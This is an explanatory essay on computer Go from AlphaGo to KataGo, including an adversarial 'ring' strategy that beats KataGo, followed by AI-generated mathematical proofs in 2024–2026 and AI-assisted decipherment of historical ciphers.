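The value network estimates the probability that the player to move will win. This is the evaluation function that Go programmers had never managed to write by hand. DeepMind trained it to predict the winner from about 30 million positions, taken from games that the policy network had played against itself.

Both networks guide the search. In each round the program goes down the tree by choosing the move with the highest score:

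score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the move's probability according to the policy network, n is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the total number of visits from the position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses 1.1 for KataGo, a later program with the same rule. With that value, and 100 visits so far, three invented moves compare as follows:

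| Move | Probability (P) | Visits (n) | Average value (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The program tries C next. If C's average value stays at 0.40, its score falls to 0.58 and the program returns to A. Under the older rule, UCT, the program tries every move at least once, because the bonus for an untried move is infinite. Under the new rule, an untried move with a probability of one in a thousand gets a bonus of only 0.01, so the program may never look at it. This lets the search go much deeper with the same number of visits, but the program can miss a good move to which the policy network gives a very low probability.

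When its search reached a new position, the first AlphaGo evaluated it with both the value network and a fast playout, and combined the results.

### The match against Fan Hui

DeepMind published the result in January 2016. On a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 99.8% of about 500 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. The distributed version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and it won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. DeepMind also reported that the networks without search played about as well as the best MCTS programs of the time.

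AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui overstates the difference in their strength. They also played five informal games with less time per move, and Fan Hui won two of them (Brundage 2016, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*).

DeepMind measured how AlphaGo's strength depended on hardware, allowing two seconds per move:

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
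| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo gained 557 points from a second GPU, more than from all the hardware added after it. Going from 2 GPUs to 280, about seven doublings, added 430 points, or 60 per doubling. That is close to what chess programs and MoGo had gained from faster hardware.

### Other programs in late 2015

Facebook, like DeepMind, combined neural networks with MCTS. Tian and Zhu (2015) describe its program, Darkforest, in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. They trained its network on four GPUs for about two weeks to predict the next three moves instead of one. The best version predicted human moves only about two percentage points more accurately than an earlier network, which had been right 55% of the time. But it won 73% of its games against the MCTS program Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per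 move, while the earlier network won 11%. A small gain in average accuracy can matter a lot in Go, because one or two critical moves often decide a game.

Without search, this version of Darkforest reached 3 dan on KGS. An estimate based on games against other programs had put an earlier network at only 4 to 5 kyu, six or seven ranks lower. With MCTS, 44 GPUs and 13 seconds per move, Darkforest reached 5 dan, about level with Zen and Crazy Stone. It came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. Tian and Zhu report that it would have won if a time-management bug had not made it lose a game against Zen.

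Zen's developers had also begun to use neural networks, according to Brundage, and an experimental version briefly reached 7 dan that January. So within a few months of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, other groups had programs that combined a policy network with tree search. Darkforest had no value network and evaluated positions with playouts, as older programs did.

### Forecasts of the first win

People at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had expected a win like AlphaGo's to take another decade. Brundage knew of no systematic survey behind this claim, though Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had made such a forecast. But in early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that a superhuman Go program was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would overtake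 the best people in four years. His prediction was one year off, although progress slowed after 2011 and an updated forecast would probably have given a later date.

In November 2013 Zen was about four stones weaker than a top professional. A forecaster using Grace's average gain of one stone a year would have expected programs to catch up around the end of 2017. The slower rate of 2011 to 2013, 0.7 stones a year, would have given 2019. Both dates are much closer to when programs did catch up than a forecast of another decade.

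### Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul in March 2016. Each player had two hours per game plus some extra time. Before the match, Brundage extrapolated the relationship between GPUs and ratings to about five minutes of computing per move, and estimated that AlphaGo would be rated around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, without any improvement in the program. But DeepMind had also improved the program, and AlphaGo won 4–1.

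Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected 78th move when AlphaGo was ahead. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that the networks had assigned the move a low probability, so the search was badly prepared for it. The selection rule makes this kind of mistake possible because it gives such moves few visits.

Around New Year 2017, a player called Master won 60 online games against professionals, including three against Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world. Almost all the games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds per move. DeepMind then revealed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. In May, Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 at normal speed in Wuzhen. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, 49 years before the Wuzhen match.

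Okun, who reported from Wuzhen, writes that the new version also needed only a tenth of the computation that AlphaGo had used against Lee and ran on a single machine. The machine used tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

### Learning without human games

DeepMind next removed the human games from the training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It has a single network that outputs both move probabilities and a value, and its search uses no playouts. Training repeats four steps:

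1. The program plays games against itself, with 1,600 search rounds for every move.
2. For each position, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who eventually won.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the division of visits, and its value closer to the result.
4. The program plays the next games with the improved network.

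This works because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to predict what the search will choose, which makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from. The loss that training reduces is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted value v with the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network gives a value of 0.2 to a position that led to a win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is a sum over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the weights θ small to prevent the network from memorizing its training games.

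AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs against 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days, on 29 million games, and it beat Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues give these ratings, measured with five seconds per move:

| Version | Opponents it is known for | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
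|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60 online games, January 2017; Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Search still mattered a great deal. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, playing the move it rated most probable, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below that of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 GPUs. Adding tree search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points.

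Better network design also contributed. Silver and colleagues compared the old and new designs by training four networks on the same games. Residual networks, a recent design from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to favor previously unknown variations. It learned to read ladders only late in its training, although human beginners meet these long chains of captures in their first lessons.

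In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. It won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, according to *Truth from Zero* (2017). This score of 0.64 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress in chess at the usual 50 points a year. AlphaZero ran on TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so part of this lead may have come from hardware. *Truth from Zero* describes the results in Go and shogi as the greater achievement, and puts AlphaGo Zero's rating more than 1,500 points above the best human players.

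The same new method produced much larger gains in Go than in chess. Chess programs already had good evaluation functions and may have been close to perfect play, while neither was true of Go programs.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Yudkowsky has repeatedly used AlphaGo as evidence that AI can advance in jumps. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion of how fast AI would transform the world, he argued that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. Nearly every component, such as rectified units or training on TPUs, had a precursor, he said, but those precursors did not lie on a smooth curve of Go strength. If he is right, methods can accumulate gradually without a gradual rise in what programs can do.

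AlphaGo Zero strengthened this view. Yudkowsky writes in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Go programs went in two years from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind lost interest. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid rise in AI capability.) AlphaGo Zero was also stronger than earlier versions, even though it used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to depend on many specialized components from many companies. Hanson replies in *How Different AGI Software* that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference to a product, but such cases are rare and most gains come from many small improvements.

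The day before the match with Lee, Brundage argued that a fair measure of the trend in computer Go must account for effort, data and hardware. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Darkforest had one or two. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of games and ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program. On a machine with one GPU, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. In Brundage's view, comparing the distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone means comparing the best a big team can do on a large cluster with the best a small team can do on a small one.

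We can check these adjustments against Darkforest. Training data explains little, because Tian and Zhu trained Darkforest on about 170,000 games from the KGS server, about as many as DeepMind used from the same server. AlphaGo Zero later did better without any human games.

Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's strength than Brundage suggests. With only two GPUs, AlphaGo was rated more than 550 points above its one-GPU version, and at least that far above Crazy Stone and Zen. The single-machine version that won 99.8% of its games had 8 GPUs. Darkforest had 44 and was only as strong as the programs AlphaGo was beating, though AlphaGo's machine had more CPUs. After the match with Lee, later versions used less hardware to play, while their ratings kept rising. Hardware mattered more for training, because generating millions of games took enormous computing power.

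That leaves the team's size and skill, and the ideas it produced, such as the value network. These are hard to separate. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Go programs were once written by a few amateurs and increasingly came from teams. But DeepMind's team was much larger than any before it. Go had been neglected, so some of the jump may reflect the sudden increase in spending.

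How far AlphaGo departed from the trend also depends on when one measures it. The ratings allow a rough calculation, starting from Zen's 6 dan in November 2013, four stones below a top professional. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win suggests that it was about one stone stronger than Lee Sedol. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, which would put AlphaGo Fan about two stones above Zen. The Elo ratings give a larger gap. AlphaGo Fan was roughly 1,000 points above Zen and Crazy Stone, and DeepMind's figures imply 200 to 370 points per stone at this level, which makes three to five stones. Master was another three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee:

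| Version | Stones above Zen in 2013 | Years ahead of trend (1 stone a year) | Years ahead of trend (0.7 stones a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 5 to 8 | 3 to 6 | 5 to 9 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 8 to 11 | 5 to 8 | 8 to 13 |

The win over Fan Hui was therefore close to the trend, or at most a few years ahead of it. Brundage was right that it looked more sudden than it was, and Yudkowsky's account leaves out the programs that had already come within a few stones of professionals. But the lead over the trend grew in the next 15 months, after Brundage wrote. A gain of six stones in that time is nearly five times the long-run rate. Using the slower trend and the larger estimates, Master passes AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. The larger estimates are probably too high, because matches between related programs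 tend to exaggerate differences in strength. The total also accumulated over three versions, none of which was a ten-year jump by itself.

Yudkowsky is right that the curve became much steeper, and a professional who judged the danger by AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui had only five months before Lee lost. AlphaGo is weaker evidence that one laboratory can stay far ahead. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. Within two years, others had built equivalents on ordinary GPUs.

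### A fifty-fold saving

AlphaZero's main training run for Go used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of the method, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. In 2019 David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, released KataGo, which became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same model. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total. Wu adds that several people had used the program to train from scratch to strong or top amateur level within days on a single GPU.

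Both programs trained on the same kind of chip, so better hardware explains none of this saving. If computing power per chip doubles every 18 to 24 months, a 50-fold improvement would take 8 to 11 years, but KataGo appeared less than a year and a half after AlphaZero. However, ELF's developers were trying to reproduce AlphaZero's results and may not have tried very hard to make training efficient. Wu also compares KataGo with Leela Zero, a volunteer project that ran for years, and conservatively estimates at least a tenfold saving.

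The saving came from several improvements, none of which was a new principle. One of them resolves a conflict in training. The network needs many finished games to learn to value positions, because each game provides only one result, but it also needs long searches to learn good moves, and these make games slow. KataGo ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns, with 600 playouts at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it ran a quick search of 100 to 200 playouts, and it trained only on the turns with a full search. It could therefore play many more games with the same computation and still learn from long searches.

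KataGo's network also predicted who would own each point of the board at the end of the game, and the winning margin. These predictions show which part of the board decided the game, which the result alone does not. Wu also improved KataGo by having its network predict the opponent's next reply, an idea from Darkforest, whose network Tian and Zhu had trained to predict future moves.

Some of these changes should work in other fields, while others depend on the rules of Go. Wu found that extra inputs describing features of the game still helped considerably. AlphaZero had succeeded without such knowledge, but it used much more computation.

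### Professional players after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019 and gave AI as a reason. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. After losing to Master, Ke Jie said that humanity had spent thousands of years improving its tactics, and computers had then shown that people were completely wrong.

Other professionals began to study with the programs, and their play improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common, and more of them were good. Some of the measured gain may come from players who memorized openings from similar programs, since another program would rate those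 moves highly.

Cheating probably does not explain the improvement in human play. The essayist Karlsson notes that the games in the data come from in-person professional tournaments with precautions against outside help. He also cites Shin, Kim and Kim, who argue that the freely available Leela Zero helped players more than AlphaGo had because people could use it to examine the reasons behind a move, while AlphaGo's published games contained only its moves.

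Go programs passed the first two of the four stages of obsolescence very quickly. In 2013 they were still slightly weaker than the weakest professionals, and by January 2017 they were beating the best. They have not reached the fourth stage, because professionals still compete in tournaments, as they do in chess. The third stage, at which a human helper no longer improves the machine's results, is harder to judge than it seemed in 2017.

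### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and was rewarded for winning. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general.

The attacker's most successful strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, a mistake that a reasonably good human player would avoid. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

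People can also learn the strategy. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during the games. Under the Elo formula, a program with a 1,500-point lead should lose only about one game in 5,600. The formula fails here because it treats strength as a single number and assumes that opponents play in the usual way. It cannot describe a program that beats every professional but loses to an otherwise weak opponent with one special strategy.

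KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others: alternately training new attackers and new defenders, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The defenses stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy.

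Despite the attacks, KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it beats the best people in normal games. The attacks show that a program can play very well on average and still make errors that an amateur would notice. A person who knew about the ring strategy could have helped KataGo by intervening in time, but would only have made its play worse in nearly every other game.

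## Mathematics and historical ciphers, 2024 to 2026

A program can learn Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. Computers can likewise check many mathematical answers and even whole proofs. Around 2024, developers began to use such checks on a large scale to train language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply. In July 2024, the best AI systems narrowly missed a gold medal in a mathematics contest for high-school students. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a proof that settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each problem.

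### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives a probability to every possible next token. It first learns to predict human text, much as AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human moves. Imitation teaches a model what mathematicians tend to write, but not whether a new argument is right. Developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning:

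1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The adjustment resembles the one DeepMind used for AlphaGo's moves, with p now standing for the probability the model gave to the whole attempt:

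change in weights = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × gradient of ln p

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight fail, each attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

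In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained its model R1-Zero. The company rewarded the model for correct answers and proper formatting, and gave it no human solutions to copy during this training. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, one of the exams used to select the US Mathematical Olympiad team, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became much longer, because it had learned to try several approaches and recheck its own steps.

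### More computing while the model works

Longer answers require more computing each time someone uses the model, but developers found that the extra computing was often worthwhile. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 86.7% without further training.

Repeated attempts help even more when a program can recognize a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

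1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. In practice the gain is smaller, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. Developers can reduce this repetition by running the copies as agents that can use tools, message each other and divide up the possible approaches.

### How Lean checks a proof

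The answer to a research problem in mathematics is usually an argument, which may run to a hundred pages. Lean is a programming language for writing such arguments in a form that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems by a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whoever or whatever found the proof, so people can rely on a proof that passes even if it came from a model that often makes mistakes.

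People must still make sure that the statement in Lean matches the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine explains in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. It is easy to get this wrong. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgot this could prove the wrong theorem.

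### From Olympiad medals to open problems

Google DeepMind trained its program AlphaProof on millions of statements in Lean, with a method based on AlphaZero. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. But people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for the whole exam. A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and kept to the time limit.

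Scores on harder tests rose too. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of new problems that can take specialists hours or days. The leading models solved less than 2% of them. That December OpenAI reported 25% for its model o3, though Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the version that OpenAI released. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5.2, not counting a harder set of problems that Epoch AI had since added.

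All these problems had known answers. OpenAI's first big claim about open problems was wrong. In October 2025 it announced that a model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print (Mentat, *The redemption proof*, 2026). Genuine results followed in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
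|---|---|
| February 14 | An OpenAI model attempts First Proof, a set of research problems with unpublished solutions |
| May 20 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| About August 1 | OpenAI publishes ten results on long-standing problems |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes proof |
| October 6 | OpenAI publishes 372 further results |
| October 26 | OpenAI publishes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture |
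| November 20 | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge settle Navier–Stokes without an outside force, and Alpöge releases a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis |

The First Proof problems came from mathematicians who had solved them in their own research. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged after feedback from experts that at least five of its model's proofs were probably correct. It added that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week.

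The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart (OpenAI, 2026). It had been open for nearly 80 years. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only barely faster than n, and more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit. PixelMind AI puts the gain in the exponent at roughly 0.014, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The proof used advanced number theory that mathematicians rarely connect with problems of this kind.

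### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in a small space, while viscosity smooths it out. The prize question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can have a blowup, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A proof that flows without an outside force stay smooth would win the prize, and so would finding a blowup under a smooth force.

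Most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem, because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup occurs (Scientific American). Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, saw the force as a way to construct a blowup. The mathematician Terence Tao outlined their method in a post on the day of OpenAI's announcement (Tao, 2026). The method is to repeatedly add small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow. The slower flow amplifies each new layer of waves exponentially, until that layer dominates and can amplify the next. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used such layers to prove a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the combined layers needed a rough force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

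About 100 OpenAI agents took some 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the effort, which began on September 1 after staff heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI had a new internal model in training and set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, along with some easier ones.

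This persuaded the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler proof and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, on September 5. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

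In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. Almost any flow solves the equations for some force f, because we can calculate the f that balances the other terms. It is hard to find a flow that blows up while f stays smooth. In OpenAI's solution, the other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

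The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each, and sent 2.7 million messages. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their total would be 880,000 hours, equal to 440 years of full-time work by one person. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI said at a news conference that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

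### The dispute over credit

The rumor had been about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had spent about a year using language models, including OpenAI's, to help extend the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On August 15 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced the result about 12 hours before OpenAI published its proof.

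Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he knew of almost nobody else working with a smooth force. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those drafts and says he got no answer. In a public statement reported by Live Science, he said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the data. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was released, and describes the proofs as significantly different. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

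The dispute also concerns a meeting on September 6, at which Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. Under the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result, and OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster alone, without Alpöge, would write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result and credit OpenAI's model. He declined both. He says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force and does not intend to claim the prize.

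The agents built on earlier research. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story. The rumor also helped, because it suggested that AI could now solve problems of this kind. Two teams with different models made closely related advances within three weeks, so the proof probably did not depend on one laboratory's secret method.

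### Proofs that people have yet to understand

OpenAI had settled the official problem, but the more natural question of whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force remained open. Buckmaster and Alpöge answered it in November, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that experts had expected their strategy. Buckmaster and Alpöge computed an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. A much simpler argument of this type shows that 2 has a square root near 1.4142. The square of 1.4142 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.4143 is slightly more, so an exact root must lie between them.

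Tao orders the November results by how well people understand them. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof for the Euler equations without a force. The corresponding Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable but needs more work to become a professionally written proof. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about a family of functions closely tied to the prime numbers, exists only as an enormous Lean file produced by an internal AI model. Mathematicians are still trying to work out the proof's strategy.

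The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns waves that come to a focus. It implies that extreme focusing is brief and that the waves are much milder at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, Yang Liang (2026) explains that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension by constructing a new auxiliary equation. The model found the proof on October 18, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI also announced a Lean-checked refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logical puzzles are for computers that hundreds of papers had relied on.

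### A jump or the end of a steady curve?

Suppose we measure progress by the number of famous open problems that AI systems have solved largely by themselves. That number was zero every year until 2026, so the past rate of progress is also zero. AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity would require dividing by that rate, so any first success on a measure like this looks like an infinite jump.

Test scores give a more useful trend. FrontierMath scores rose from about 2% to 40% in 13 months. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a straight line fits them poorly, and the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is a better scale. On that scale, scores rose from −3.9 to −0.4. Another nine months at the same pace would have produced a score of about 88% in September 2026. This trend would have led someone to expect AI to solve most of a very hard test by the time OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes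 proof. The estimate is rough because it uses only two points, measured by different organizations. It also doesn't measure how much harder a Millennium problem is than a FrontierMath problem.

Progress was far faster than in chess, where programs took decades to go from beginner to champion. AI went from a gold medal in a high-school contest to a Millennium problem in 14 months. But there were clear steps in between, including First Proof in February and the unit distance conjecture in May. OpenAI described the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as a "step change in performance", and it may have been a real jump within the company, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had already come close to a proof without it.

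Progress also looked more sudden because people had not been asking models to solve such problems. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, users got two other models, Sol and Fable, to prove one of the results in an ordinary chat. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls this a "mathematical proofs overhang". It resembles a hardware overhang, but the unused resource was the ability of existing models. These users did have an advantage because they already knew that AI could solve the problem.

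The October results suggest that many open problems were just within AI's reach. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and got 372 results, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result used 1 to 20 million tokens and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof, the most famous result of 2026, took at least 6,500 times as many tokens, so very high spending explains it better than it explains the hundreds of results that followed.

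Most forecasters had expected this to take much longer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., January 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The typical respondent gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27. AI solved such a problem in about three years. In November 2024 Tao expected the hardest FrontierMath problems to resist AI for "several years at least". His 2023 prediction that AI in 2026 would be a trustworthy co-author if people used it properly was closer. By September 3, 2026, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) considered a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes "increasingly realistic".

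The evidence fits a very steep climb better than a single jump, though anyone who followed only expert opinion would have had little warning. The survey forecast missed by 24 years, but that does not make the advance a 24-year discontinuity, because the forecast was based on opinions and not on a measured trend.

### Historical ciphers

People who work on old ciphers saw a similar change on a smaller scale. In a simple substitution cipher, each symbol stands for one letter, so a codebreaker can count the symbols and match the most common ones with common letters such as E. Writers made this harder by using several symbols for the same letter. According to Hiru News, a researcher solved a letter from the Thirty Years' War that had up to eight symbols for E by going back and forth between specialized software and her own knowledge of old German.

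Like a proof, a proposed solution is much easier to check than to find, because a wrong key usually gives nonsense. This works only if the message is long enough. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the length at which only one key is likely to give sensible text:

length = log₂(number of keys) / redundancy per letter

A simple substitution cipher with 26 letters has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, or about 88 bits. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so the formula gives 88 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. A cipher with more symbols has more keys, so solving it requires a longer message. Some enciphered messages are too short to solve from the text alone. In February 2026, Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* reported that Sergey Ryabov had solved a short passage from 1574 by finding another letter with the decipherment in its margin.

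Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps a list of unsolved ciphers on his site, Cryptiana. In October he told the news agency AFP that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, The Straits Times, 2026). One of these people, the engineer Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. This took six hours, and might have taken weeks without digital tools. Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. Others used Anthropic's models.

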